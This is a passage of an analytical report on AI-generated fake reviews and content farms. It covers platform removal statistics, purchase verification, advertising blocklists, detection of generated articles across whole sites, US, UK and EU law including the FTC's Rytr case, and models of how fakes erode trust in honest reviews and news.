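| Yelp, 2025 | 22 million | 11% removed by its staff or through account closures, 17% not recommended |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 31.1 million | 2.7 million as fraudulent |

These numbers measure effort. If a platform receives *N* reviews, of which *F* are fake, and its system has recall *r* and a false positive rate *f* (here for fakes, not generated text), the number of removals is

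removals = *rF* + *f*(*N* − *F*)

The company publishes the left side, but nobody outside it knows *r*, *F* or *f*. Suppose all 7.8 million of Trustpilot's removals were correct. The published figure would be the same whether the site received 8 million fakes and caught 97.5% of them or received 15.6 million and caught half.

The 91% is easy to misread for the same reason. It is the share of removed reviews that software took down without help from Trustpilot's 200 or more specialists, but NewsIreland.EU described it as the share of fake feedback that automated systems caught. Neither number includes fakes that nobody noticed. The remaining 9% comes to about 700,000 reviews, or at most 14 per specialist per working day, not counting those they examined and left up.

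Amazon's total is the hardest to interpret. Amazon had given a more exact figure for 2024, when it blocked over 275 million suspected fake reviews. Tens of millions of customers contribute reviews, so a number this large suggests that a large share of the blocked reviews came from programs that submit them in bulk. Such attempts take little effort to make and are probably easy to stop. A single bot can add a million blocked attempts to the total. The total doesn't include fake reviews that get through, such as one by a person who was recruited to write it and had the purchase refunded.

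Changes in removals over time don't reliably show whether fake reviews are becoming more common. Google's *A look at how we tackle fake and fraudulent contributed content* says the company removed 20 million fewer reviews in 2020 than in 2019 because people went out less during the pandemic and wrote fewer reviews. At Yelp, the share of reviews removed by staff or through account closures rose from 3% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Much of that increase probably came from a 138% rise in account closures, which also remove the accounts' reviews. Closures rose mainly because of scammers posing as airline phone support. Trustpilot's removals rose by 73%, from 4.5 million in 2024, which could mean more fakes, better detection or a lower threshold for deleting reviews.

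A platform could estimate how many fakes it misses by thoroughly investigating a random sample of the reviews it published. If Trustpilot investigated 10,000 reviews and found 300 fakes, the same rate among the 62.2 million it left up would mean it missed about 1.9 million. Its recall would then be about 81% if all its removals were correct. None of the published totals includes such an estimate. The estimate would be a lower bound on the number missed, because investigators would also miss some fake reviews of refunded purchases.

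Outsiders can test a platform by planting fakes. Which? went undercover to buy reviews from brokers, and the reviews appeared on Google, even though Google had told it that automated systems scan every review before publication. Kay Dean, a former federal investigator who runs the watchdog Fake Review Watch, told ABC News that she can find hundreds or thousands of fakes on any day without automation. Neither result shows what share of fakes platforms catch, but both suggest that platforms miss more than their large removal totals imply.

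### Customers who write with a chatbot

Platforms disagree about whether genuine customers may use AI to write reviews. Spokespeople for Amazon and Trustpilot told ABC News in 2024 that customers could post AI-assisted reviews if the reviews reflected a genuine experience. Amazon's guidelines have no clause on AI tools. They require reviews to be honest and based on authentic experience, and a review polished with AI can meet both conditions.

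Yelp's *Content Guidelines*, as they stood in 2024, forbade users to create, draft or revise reviews with chatbots or other AI tools. Tripadvisor also bans generated reviews, though Foley told CNBC that most are not fake and come from ordinary travellers who want to polish their writing. She justified the ban by saying that the site would otherwise become a "sea of sameness".

Tripadvisor removed 214,000 reviews in 2024 because it believed a model had written them. If Foley's description applies to those reviews, the company deleted the real experiences of more than 100,000 travellers. She has a point about sameness, since a review that mentions the broken lift is more useful than one that praises the "convenient location", and a chatbot given rough notes may well leave out the lift. But a rule against uninformative reviews would address that problem directly, and would also cover the many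 dull reviews that people write unaided.

Yelp's rule matches what a detector measures, which is whether a model wrote the text. Yelp's systems filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected generated reviews in 2025, about 2.3% of the total, and any that a model did write broke the rule. On Amazon, a review written by a model doesn't necessarily break the rules. But Yelp's ban on revising reviews with a model is hard to enforce, because detectors often miss text that a person drafted and a model revised. The ban therefore mainly affects people who read the guidelines and obey them, and it falls hardest on customers who are unsure of their English.

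On balance, Amazon and Trustpilot's rule seems better because it forbids what harms buyers, which is reviews of experiences that never took place. To enforce it, however, a platform has to find out whether the reviewer had the experience, which again raises the question of how to prove it.

### Requiring proof of purchase

Meng and colleagues recommended purchase verification. If neither people nor chat models can tell from the text whether a review is genuine, a platform can ask for other evidence. The idea is sound but limited, and it mainly makes fake reviews more expensive.

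Suppose a thermometer sells for $25, costs the seller $6 to make, and brings in $17.25 after the platform's commission and delivery charges. For each fake review with a verified purchase, the seller receives $17.25, refunds $25 and gives away a $6 product, a loss of $13.75. Thirty such reviews cost about $410. Without the purchases, thirty generated reviews would cost perhaps thirty cents, plus the cost of the accounts used to post them. These prices are illustrative, but the difference explains why verification can remove most casual fake reviews and still leave the market that Osborne describes, for sellers who expect a higher rating to be profitable.

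Purchase verification probably works better against attacks on competitors than against firms' fake praise of their own products. A firm that wants to post thirty one-star reviews of a rival's thermometer has to buy thirty of them, which gives the rival money, and it gets a refund only if it returns them. Lerman and colleagues found a relative rise in one-star ratings among unverified Trustpilot reviews, which fits this explanation.

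A strict rule requiring proof of purchase would exclude honest people who can't provide it. Someone who received a vacuum cleaner as a gift, bought it in a shop or paid a plumber in cash has as much to say as any other reviewer, and so does a customer who paid a deposit to a builder who never turned up. About 40% of the Trustpilot reviews in Lerman's data were unverified, and a strict rule would have excluded all of them, fake or not. It may affect complaints most, because dissatisfied customers have often cancelled, walked out or received nothing.

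The remedy also depends on who handles the payment. Amazon processes it and can check it at no extra cost. Yelp and Google usually don't, so they would have to ask for a receipt, and a garage door company that wants fake reviews can issue its own receipts. For marketplaces, labelling verified reviews and giving them more weight in the average seems better than banning the rest, since shoppers get most of the protection and can still read reviews from people who received the product as a gift. For local services, verification offers much less protection, and platforms will have to keep relying on behavioural evidence.

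### Search rules, advertising lists and labels

Platforms can't ask news sites for proof of purchase, as they can with reviewers. But AI content farms need readers and usually advertisers, and the companies that send them readers or place ads on their sites can refuse to do so.

Since March 2024, Google's spam policies have prohibited "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users, whether software or people write them. Google therefore doesn't need to prove that a model wrote the pages, but it does need to judge their purpose. Many similar pages aren't proof of abuse, since a local newspaper may publish automated weather reports. Another rule covers buying expired web addresses to exploit their old ranking. It may not apply to Brown Brothers Media, which acquired publications that readers still knew.

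Enforcing the rules is the larger problem, as the prominence of Brown Brothers Media's titles in Google News showed. Google's newer rule against fake bylines may be easier to enforce, because an investigator can check whether an author exists without determining what the publisher intended.

Advertisers can act without waiting for Google. NewsGuard sells a constantly updated list of AI content farms that works inside large ad-buying platforms such as The Trade Desk. Before bidding for a space, an advertiser's program checks the list and does not bid if the site is on it. The space then goes to the next bidder, usually at a lower price, so a blocklist reduces a farm's income but does not necessarily end it.

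Blocklists could make the farm in the earlier example unprofitable. It publishes 1,000 articles a month, which cost $10 to generate and earn about $80. If blocklists cut the price it gets for each view by 90%, the same views would earn about $8, less than the articles cost to generate. An article would then need 50 views to cover its one-cent cost, but the 990 weakest articles got only 20 each. The operator would have to publish less or find more readers.

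Such a fall happens only if most major advertisers use a blocklist, and blocklists lag behind new sites. If 400 farms appear each month and each takes two weeks to find, about 200 are unlisted at any time. Blocklists also have little effect on influence operations like Storm-1516, which don't depend on advertising.

Labels that disclose the use of AI rely on the publisher's honesty. Russell and colleagues found that even real newspapers seldom disclose generated text, and an operator who invents reporters has no reason to be more candid. A third party can label the site instead, as NewsGuard does for its clients, but only readers who use a product that carries the label will see it.

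### Why a whole site is easier to judge

Content farms are much easier to find than generated reviews because a farm publishes dozens of articles a day, each several hundred words long, in one place and under one owner. A review may have only 30 words and come from an account with a handful of posts.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human articles and examines 100 articles from a newspaper that people write. On average it flags one. If its errors are independent, the chance of ten or more flags is

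P(*X* ≥ 10) = Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.000000076

where the sum runs from *k* = 10 to 100 and C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* articles out of 100. That is about one in 13 million. A site that generates half its articles would get about 48 flags from a detector with 95% recall. A threshold of ten would therefore separate the two almost perfectly, using a detector whose verdict on any one article might be wrong.

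The calculation fails when the errors aren't independent, and articles from one newspaper are often similar. The same editor may edit every story to the same structure, the paper may specialise in market reports or football results, or its staff may write in a second language. If the detector mistakes the resulting style for a model's, it will repeatedly misclassify the paper's articles.

Suppose that 2% of human-written sites have a house style that makes the detector flag half their articles, and that it never flags articles from the other 98%. The detector's false positive rate over all human-written articles is still 1%, but one human-written site in 50 gets more than ten flags. If errors were independent, one in 13 million would. Examining 1,000 articles from an affected site wouldn't help, because the errors repeat. The share of flagged articles would vary between sites as much as if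 only two independent articles from each had been tested.

Real detectors lie somewhere between these cases. Pangram rarely flags human text, but a single false positive rate for a whole test set doesn't show whether the errors cluster in a few publications. A detector can misjudge every human text in an unfamiliar style, as Schäfer and colleagues' news-trained detector did when it flagged every human-written Google review.

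In NewsGuard's system, analysts check the sites that Pangram's software flags. The best reason for this step is that the software may mistake a formulaic house style for machine writing. Analysts can look for evidence other than style, such as whether the reporters exist, whether the site discloses its use of AI and whether any article contains a leftover chatbot error message. A small paper with a formulaic style would usually pass because an analyst could reach its staff by phone.

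The division of labour is practical because each decision covers thousands of articles. At 300 to 500 new farms a month, analysts have to confirm perhaps 10 to 17 a day and also reject the false positives. NewsGuard's announcement does not include an error rate for the finished list.

Site-level detection also has limits. A newspaper that generates 9% of its articles may fall below the threshold, and classifying it as a content farm would be wrong. A publication bought for its reputation has years of human articles in its archive, so the detector needs to sample recent ones. The method doesn't help with the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose few articles may not even be generated. Here, as with fake reviews, behaviour is better evidence than wording, since the operator registered nearly all the sites in the Beacon's network at once.

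### How chatbots choose sources

A chatbot that searches the web typically turns the user's question into search queries, receives a list of pages, reads some of them and writes an answer with citations. Its developer can screen out bad sources at each step by removing sites from the index, ranking them lower or instructing the model to prefer certain publishers. Developers disclose little about how they do this, so outsiders mostly infer it from the citations.

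Relevance and coverage seem to matter a lot in which review sites chatbots cite. Seer Interactive examined 804,491 AI responses about 1,926 brands on four AI platforms in March 2026, according to Business Quarter. The responses cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as the next most cited review site. Trustpilot paid for the study and benefits from the result, but the result is plausible because an open site that covers a very large number of companies will often have the most text on any given one. It doesn't show that chatbots select reviews for reliability. A fake review that gets past Trustpilot's checks can end up in a chatbot's summary, where the shopper sees neither the reviewer's history nor any warning on the company's page.

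In NPR's test, ChatGPT cited the Beacon's network, while Gemini and Google search avoided it. One possible reason besides relevance is that Google's products share signals about a site's age and reputation, though Gemini also declined to answer some questions.

A rule against citing sites less than three months old would have kept the whole network out of ChatGPT's answers in October. It would also have excluded any honest local newsroom that opened that autumn. Amazon makes the same trade-off when it requires new customers to spend $50 before they can review anything. A narrower rule could target groups of sites that one operator registers together and fills with articles in large batches, since a real newsroom seldom opens 37 local papers on the same day. Developers could also use a list such as NewsGuard's, or have the chatbot state who publishes a site and when it launched.

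## What the law requires of tools, sellers, publishers and platforms

Amazon, Yelp and Google can change their own rules on reviews at will. Lawmakers and regulators have added duties that companies can't change, which apply to makers of writing tools, sellers, platforms and publishers. How well each duty works depends largely on what an authority has to prove. To enforce a ban on fake reviews, it needs evidence that nobody had the experience described, which can come from customer records or payments. But a duty to label generated text can be enforced only with evidence that a model chose the words, and the text alone is often not enough to show this.

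### Makers of writing tools

Rytr LLC sells subscriptions to an AI writing assistant that drafts emails, blog posts, adverts and some 40 other kinds of text. In April 2021 it added an option called "Testimonial & Review". Users chose a tone, such as "convincing" or "critical", and typed a few keywords, and Rytr returned up to three drafts. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, accused Rytr of breaking the law by offering this option.

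The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Rytr LLC* gives an example in which a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". Rytr generated a review in the voice of a delighted owner whose dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. According to the FTC, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another generated over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in a single month, or about 1,260 a day.

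The FTC's first charge was that Rytr had given users the means to deceive. Its drafts contained specific details that the user had never entered, many of which would matter to a buyer, so anyone who posted a draft unchanged would almost certainly be posting something false. Courts have long held that a company breaks the law if it gives others the means to mislead the public, and on this view Rytr was liable even though it had posted nothing itself.

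The second charge was unfairness, which in US law means that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. The FTC argued that a flood of fake reviews would lead people to waste money and take sales from honest firms. It said buyers couldn't avoid this harm because they couldn't tell the fake reviews from real ones. It saw no offsetting benefit, because the option's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews.

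Rytr settled with the FTC, which voted 3–2 in December 2024 to approve a final order barring the company from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose.

Andrew Ferguson, one of the two commissioners who voted against, accepted in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that supplying the means of deception can be illegal, but argued that the courts had limited the idea. In the 1922 case that established it, a clothing company had sold shops garments falsely labelled as wool. Later cases involved punch boards made for illegal lotteries. Those products were deceptive in themselves or had no honest use, whereas a customer could use Rytr to draft a truthful review. Ferguson argued that the supplier of a product with both honest and dishonest uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it to deceive.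 Otherwise, he argued, the makers of pencils and word processors would also be liable.

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) mainly disputed the charge of unfairness. Holyoak argued that the injury was speculative, because the FTC had not alleged that anyone posted any of the drafts, and that the FTC had ignored the benefits of a drafting aid. For example, a dog owner who read Rytr's line about shedding might remember that the dog now shed more, and correct the review to say so. She also pointed out that Rytr had already withdrawn the option.

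On 22 December 2025, with Ferguson now its chairman, the FTC voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first step to carry out the White House's AI Action Plan, which directed the agency to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely follows the reasoning of the two dissents, that Rytr had not written deceptive marketing for its customers, that its product was not inherently deceptive, and that the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew of any fraud.

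The dissenters seem right about the option itself. The FTC didn't support its claim that the option had almost no honest use, and its claim that the reviews would be false assumed that users posted drafts without editing them. But the argument about pencils doesn't settle the case of the heaviest users. Reading 83,000 reviews at ten seconds each would take 230 hours, and no customer has hired enough movers to write that many from experience. The FTC could have brought a narrower case alleging that Rytr knew what a few dozen accounts were producing and kept serving them, which would have come much closer to meeting Ferguson's own test.

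Such a case would also need proof that the reviews had appeared somewhere. If the company had kept its output, investigators could look for them without a detector by searching review sites for the same sentences. A tool's maker is often the only party with records that show who worded a review. Even a successful case would achieve little, because a general chatbot will also write the dog shampoo review, and the Rytr order covered only services dedicated to reviews or promoted for writing them.

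### Sellers

The law is much firmer on businesses that post or buy fake reviews. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took effect on 21 October 2024, bans businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what happened when they did. It also bans businesses from buying such reviews if they knew or should have known that the reviews were false.

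The rule also forbids paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. This covers the refunds for five-star reviews arranged in Facebook groups, even when the reviewer used the product. According to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), the rule lets the FTC go straight to federal court and seek civil penalties of over $53,000 per violation.

The FTC's rule contains no requirements specific to AI, but it applies to generated reviews, as the law firm Mintz (2024) noted. The FTC gave generative AI as one reason false reviews had become so common, according to Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule Announced*. The legal test concerns the reviewer's experience, so a review from an invented customer breaks the rule whether an employee or a chatbot wrote it. The buyer who had a chatbot polish the kettle review does not break it.

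FTC staff explain in a Q&A for businesses that ordinary consumers can't be liable under the rule, even if they take money for a five-star review, but brokers can. A seller has no general duty to investigate every review it pays for, but it may be liable if it ignores clear warning signs, such as reviews that arrive too soon after purchase, come in an unusual burst or describe the wrong product. These signs are similar to the behavioural evidence that platforms use and don't depend on who worded the review.

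The FTC was slow to begin enforcing its rule on consumer reviews. On 22 December 2025, the day it set aside the Rytr order, it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* calls this the agency's first public enforcement action under the rule. The timing fits Ferguson's argument in his dissent that the law should punish people who lie with AI rather than the tool.

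The first case to end in a payment concerned TruHeight, a supplement that its makers said would help children grow taller. In April 2026 the FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews that the company's website presented as coming from customers. It also alleged that the company had offered free or discounted products for five-star reviews and used fake profiles, run by bots, to post software-generated comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. The final order imposed a $4 million judgment, of which the FTC suspended all but $750,000 because the company and its owners couldn't pay the rest.

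If "several thousand" means 3,000 reviews, the $750,000 payment, which also settled the false health claims, comes to $250 per review. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a fake review earns a seller $40 in extra profit. A $53,000 penalty would make the review unprofitable on average even if the chance of paying it were only one in 1,000. With a $250 payment, the chance would have to exceed 16%. The rule's deterrent effect therefore depends on courts and settlements setting penalties closer to the maximum than this one did, or on sellers thinking that they might.

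A second case shows how investigators can prove that reviews are fake without determining whether a person or a machine wrote them. In May 2026 the US Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago-area company accused of posing as thousands of local repair firms. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) cites reviews by "Lance Smith", who gave five stars to 29 electrical contractors in different cities at around the same time. The company had invented all 29 contractors, its customer database had no record of Smith, and its reply to one of his reviews thanked "James".

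Smith's reviews look very much like a chatbot's, since they praise one team after another as "highly skilled" and "punctual", but the plaintiffs don't need to prove that a chatbot wrote them. They also cite a dozen five-star reviews of the company's app from accounts that seem to have come from a single internet address, and the defendants' admission that third parties created reviews that didn't come from customers. The Smith reviews date from about January 2024, before the rule took effect, so they support the general charge of deception better than the claim for civil penalties, which will probably depend on later reviews.

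The FTC has continued to include reviews in wider fraud cases. In October 2026 it persuaded a court to halt a company that sold help to victims of sexual blackmail. The FTC's allegations included deceptive review practices (*FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme*, 2026).

### Platforms

American law requires very little of platforms. The FTC's rule exempts a website that merely hosts consumer reviews, and the agency's staff say a host has no duty to screen them or contact reviewers. A shop is liable for fake reviews it writes or buys for its own site, but not for hosting fakes that other people post.

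British law places duties on platforms as well as sellers. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect on 6 April 2025, defines a fake review as one that purports to reflect a person's genuine experience but doesn't. It bans submitting or commissioning such reviews, hiding that a reviewer received an incentive, and offering traders services that facilitate either practice. A tool sold for writing fake reviews might fall under that last ban, though a British court would probably face the same dispute about honest uses that divided the FTC.

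The Act also requires any trader that publishes reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fakes off its site and remove those that get through. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide for itself that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Under the previous law, the CMA had to go to court. Its investigations of Google and Amazon under that law began in 2021 and ended only in 2025, when both companies promised to do more against fake reviews. The CMA said it would spend the first three months of the new regime helping businesses comply with the rules on reviews.

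A duty to take reasonable steps suits fake reviews because reading the text isn't enough to identify them. The CMA doesn't have to prove that a particular review is fake or that a model wrote it. It can examine whether a platform acts on complaints, looks for links between accounts and penalises the businesses that benefit. It could also use its information-gathering powers to investigate a random sample of published reviews and estimate how many fakes a platform misses. The word "reasonable" weakens the duty, because a platform that catches half its fakes may have done enough, and companies will argue that more checks would drive away honest reviewers.

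European Union law mainly requires traders to be open about their reviews. Since May 2022, traders that show consumer reviews have had to tell shoppers whether and how they check that the reviews come from people who used or bought the product. The law also bans claiming that reviews come from real customers without taking reasonable and proportionate steps to verify it, and bans submitting or commissioning false reviews. A site that checks nothing can comply with the disclosure rule by saying so, though few large platforms would want to.

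The EU's Digital Services Act also gives some protection to people whose reviews are removed. The platform has to give the author its reasons and say whether it used automated means. All but the smallest platforms must let the author complain free of charge, and may not leave the outcome entirely to software. The Lisbon customer with the faulty vacuum cleaner could therefore get a person to look at the case. That would help if the site accepts chatbot-polished reviews, but if it bans them, the removal would be correct under its terms.

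### Publishers

The EU's AI Act is the only law covered here whose duty depends on how the text was produced. Article 50 requires anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" to disclose this. Under the Act's timetable, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Breaches can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty covers both true and false articles, whether a model paraphrased another outlet's story or wrote the article from scratch. A review of a thermometer is unlikely to count as a matter of public interest.

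However, a publisher needn't disclose anything if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for it. An editor who reads a generated weather report before it goes out can publish it without a label. Ordinary newsrooms are therefore free to do what Russell and colleagues found American newspapers doing, as long as somebody checks the copy. The law mainly targets sites that publish generated text without checking it.

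The cost of human review depends on how thorough it has to be. Reading a 750-word article takes about three minutes, which would cost a content farm around $1 at $20 an hour. That is a hundred times the one cent it cost to generate the article. At $2 per 1,000 views, the article would need 500 extra views to cover the cost of reading it, far more than most of a farm's articles get. If review meant 20 minutes of fact-checking, it would cost nearly $7. A farm that wanted to obey the law would therefore do better to label its articles, while a dishonest one would falsely claim that an editor had read them all.

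To disprove that claim, a regulator would have to show that a model wrote or altered the text and that no real review took place. A detector can give good evidence on the first point for a whole site, but much less for a single story. The text seldom shows whether anyone reviewed it, so the publisher's records would be better evidence on the second. An editor can't have reviewed an article that went online seconds after the report it paraphrases, and three employees can't have checked 10,000 articles in a month. An invented editor can't hold editorial responsibility either, so a fake masthead would undermine the publisher's defence.

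Article 50 also requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output, including text, in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. The marks could make authorship easier to prove, but they would have the same limits as any watermark. The requirement doesn't apply where the system only assists with standard editing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market extra time to add the marks, without postponing the publishers' duty to disclose.

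The Act applies to operators outside the EU if people inside it use the output, so in principle it covers a Russian network that publishes fake local papers for German readers. But a fine would have little effect on an operator in Moscow with no assets in Europe. Authorities may have more success acting against the companies that host such a site, sell its advertising or send it readers.

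## What undetectable text does to trust in genuine reviews and news

The people behind fakes face legal penalties, at least when an authority can find them. Fakes also harm honest reviewers and reporters, because readers who can't tell which texts are genuine have reason to trust them all a little less.

### How fake praise devalues honest praise

Suppose a product is either good or poor, and a shopper thinks the two equally likely. Genuine customers review a good product positively 90% of the time and a poor one 30% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the odds that the product is good after the shopper reads one review:

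odds after = odds before × P(review | good) / P(review | poor)

A positive review is three times as likely for a good product as for a poor one, so it raises the shopper's belief that the product is good from 50% to 75% (odds of 1:1 to 3:1).

Suppose instead that half of all reviews are fake and positive, whatever the product's quality, and that the shopper knows this but can't tell which ones are fake. A review of a good product is then positive with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and a review of a poor one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The ratio of these probabilities falls from 3 to about 1.46, and one positive review raises the shopper's belief that the product is good only to 59%. The shopper now needs three positive reviews to become as confident as one used to make them.

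When half the reviews are fake positives, a negative review is as informative as before. The fakes halve the chance that a review is negative, from 10% to 5% for good products and from 70% to 35% for poor ones, so a negative review is still seven times as likely for a poor product. With or without the fakes, it lowers a shopper's belief that the product is good from 50% to 12.5%. Positive reviews become less informative, and it takes six of them to outweigh a negative one, compared with two when all reviews are honest.

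| Fake reviews as a share of all reviews | Belief after one positive review | Belief after one negative review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 12.5% |
| 15%, all positive | 69% | 12.5% |
| 50%, all positive | 59% | 12.5% |
| 50%, of which 40 points positive and 10 negative | 61% | 25% |

Estimates of the share of fake reviews in real shops are far below half. At 15%, the top of Alma Economics' range for the UK, honest praise still has most of its influence on shoppers. But shoppers discount reviews according to how many they think are fake, and someone who has just read an alarming article may well guess half.

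If readers could recognise every fake, they would ignore them all, and honest praise would keep its full value. Platforms can restore some of that value by removing fakes. If half of a site's reviews were fake and it deleted 80% of those, one in six of the remaining reviews would be fake. A positive review would then raise a shopper's belief that the product is good to 69%, but only if the shopper knew about the clean-up and believed it had worked.

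### What honest sellers lose

The economist George Akerlof described an extreme form of this problem in his 1970 article "The Market for 'Lemons'". Used-car buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one, a "lemon", will pay only what an average car is worth. Some owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse, the price falls again, and more good cars leave the market.

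Reviews help buyers tell good products from poor ones, and fake reviews undo part of that help. Suppose a good product is worth $30 to a shopper and a poor one $10, and shoppers pay whatever they expect a product to be worth after reading one review. With honest reviews, the good product sells for $23.75 on average and the poor one for $16.25. When half of the reviews are fake praise, the averages are $21.41 and $18.59. The fakes shift an average of $2.34 per sale from the seller of the good product to the seller of the poor one, even though both products have the same share of fakes. If the good product costs $22 to make and deliver, its seller goes from a small profit to a loss and has reason to stop selling it.

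The measured effect is much smaller than Akerlof's model suggests. Gandhi estimates it at only 6 cents a sale for the median honest seller on Amazon. Real shoppers read more than one review and can return a bad product or buy a brand they know, so they are not as ignorant as Akerlof's buyers.

Honest sellers may still feel the loss keenly. In an April 2026 survey by Local Impact of 400 owners and managers of local US businesses, 70% suspected competitors of using fake praise, according to the trade magazine Chain Store Age. Only 28% said platforms had promptly removed reviews they had reported as fake. Owners may be wrong about their rivals, and may easily mistake an angry customer's review for a fake one. But even a mistaken belief that rivals cheat adds to the temptation Osborne describes to buy reviews.

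### Whether fake complaints do more damage

In the model, one fake compliment that a firm posts about itself raises a shopper's belief in the firm from 50% to 59%, while one fake complaint about a rival cuts belief in the rival from 50% to 12.5%. There is some evidence that firms post such complaints. *Fake It Till You Make It*, a study of Yelp, found that restaurants are more likely to receive unfavourable fake reviews when they face more competition, and Lerman and colleagues found that one-star ratings on Trustpilot rose after new language models were released.

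Yet most sellers who buy reviews buy praise. One likely reason is that a firm gets the whole benefit of praise for its own product, but if it drives customers away from one of ten rivals, the other nine will gain most of them. Fake complaints also become less effective as they become more common. The last row of the table shows that if only one review in ten is a fake complaint, a negative review cuts belief to 25% instead of 12.5%. Genuine complaints about good products are rare, so it doesn't take many fakes to outnumber them. Readers don't seem to have adjusted to this yet, since Meng's participants doubted glowing reviews and tended to accept complaints.

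Fake complaints can also backfire. Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, found that fake negative reviews on Apple's App Store pushed the targeted apps higher up the charts. One possible explanation is that the store's ranking rewards attention as well as score. The model covers only what shoppers believe after reading a review, so it leaves out any effect of reviews on which apps shoppers see.

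### What shoppers do in practice

The model also assumes that shoppers discount reviews correctly, but they probably discount them too little. The University of South Florida (2025) describes five experiments in which Dezhi Yin and co-authors asked people to classify reviews as real or fake. Participants showed a *truth bias*, a tendency to assume that information is true unless there is strong evidence against it. Too little discounting would also help explain the shopping experiment by Akesson and colleagues, in which fake reviews roughly doubled the number of people who chose the worst product.

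People's stated views are much harsher. BestLyfe Group's *Nearly 9 in 10 Consumers Oppose AI-Generated Reviews, New Research Shows* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of more than 2,350 people who use online reviews. It found that 88% opposed generated reviews and 83% said they would avoid a business they learned had fake or paid ones. Yelp, which bans generated reviews, commissioned the survey. It left out people who have stopped using reviews, so it can't show how many have done so. The 83% figure also applies only when people know a business has fake or paid reviews, and shoppers rarely know that.

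Yelp sometimes posts alerts about suspected manipulation, which usually stay up for about 90 days. Yi Cao, an accounting professor, studied what happens to businesses that are caught, and George Mason University (2026) says the outcome "isn't pretty" for those who cheat. Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) reports that fake praise can damage a firm's reputation and lose it consumers' trust. The story adds that Yelp relies substantially on consumers' reports to find fakes. Many businesses with alerts may therefore have already annoyed their customers, and some would have lost trust even without an alert.

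The most detailed data come from Watson, Matherly and Kirmani (2026), in *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform*. They collected all available reviews of the 4,963 businesses that received Yelp alerts between 2012 and 2023 and compared their quarterly ratings with those of about 150,000 other businesses. Ratings at the alerted businesses began to rise almost four years before the alert and peaked at about a third of a star above the baseline. They fell back to the baseline in the quarter of the alert and mostly stayed close to it for the next three years. The number of reviews also fell immediately.

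Watson and colleagues conclude that consumers penalise businesses with alerts, but these data alone don't show it. Ratings fell only to their level before the manipulation. If the fake reviews stopped, ratings and the number of reviews would fall the same way even if no genuine customer cared about the alert.

Their experiment is better evidence. They showed 303 people a Yelp page for a café, and half first saw an alert that someone had offered payment for reviews. The alert lowered average trust in the café's reviews from 3.65 to 2.94 on a five-point scale and interest in visiting the café from 4.84 to 4.26 on a seven-point scale. It also lowered the share of people who read any of the reviews from 78% to 65%. However, it raised their opinion of Yelp's integrity from 4.48 to 5.17. People who saw the alert blamed the café and credited the site with catching the offer.

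The model predicts the opposite for fakes that nobody catches, where distrust spreads to every seller. An alert shows shoppers which business's good reviews to discount, so praise for other businesses can keep its value. Amazon removes fake reviews quietly, which protects the average rating but doesn't give shoppers this information. But *Red Flag! The Consequences of Alerting Consumer to Fake Reviews* argues that people overcorrect when they see an alert. Yelp has already taken the suspect reviews out of the average, so a diner who also marks the café down counts the same fraud twice.

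### What labels do to true stories

News sites can disclose that a model wrote a story, and the EU now requires some of them to do so. In principle, labels let readers keep their full trust in everything else. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested the effect in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them.

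Labeling a headline as AI-generated had a third as large an effect as labeling it as false. Participants rated the AI-labeled headlines lower because they assumed that a model had written the whole article with no human supervision. That assumption is wrong, and the lower rating undeserved, when a newsroom's editors check every generated weather report. But if publishers follow the EU's rule, which exempts edited text, the label will appear mainly on articles that nobody checked, and the assumption will usually be right.

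Voluntary labeling puts honest publishers at a disadvantage. A local paper that discloses its use of AI loses some of its readers' trust, and a content farm with invented reporters avoids that loss by disclosing nothing. This gives the paper a reason to stay silent, and may partly explain why Russell and colleagues found so few disclosures in American newspapers. Labels could even help the farm if readers come to assume that a person wrote anything without one. Later research is mixed on whether disclosure always lowers credibility, and a label describing what the editor did would probably reduce trust less than a bare "AI-generated".

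### Scepticism and discernment

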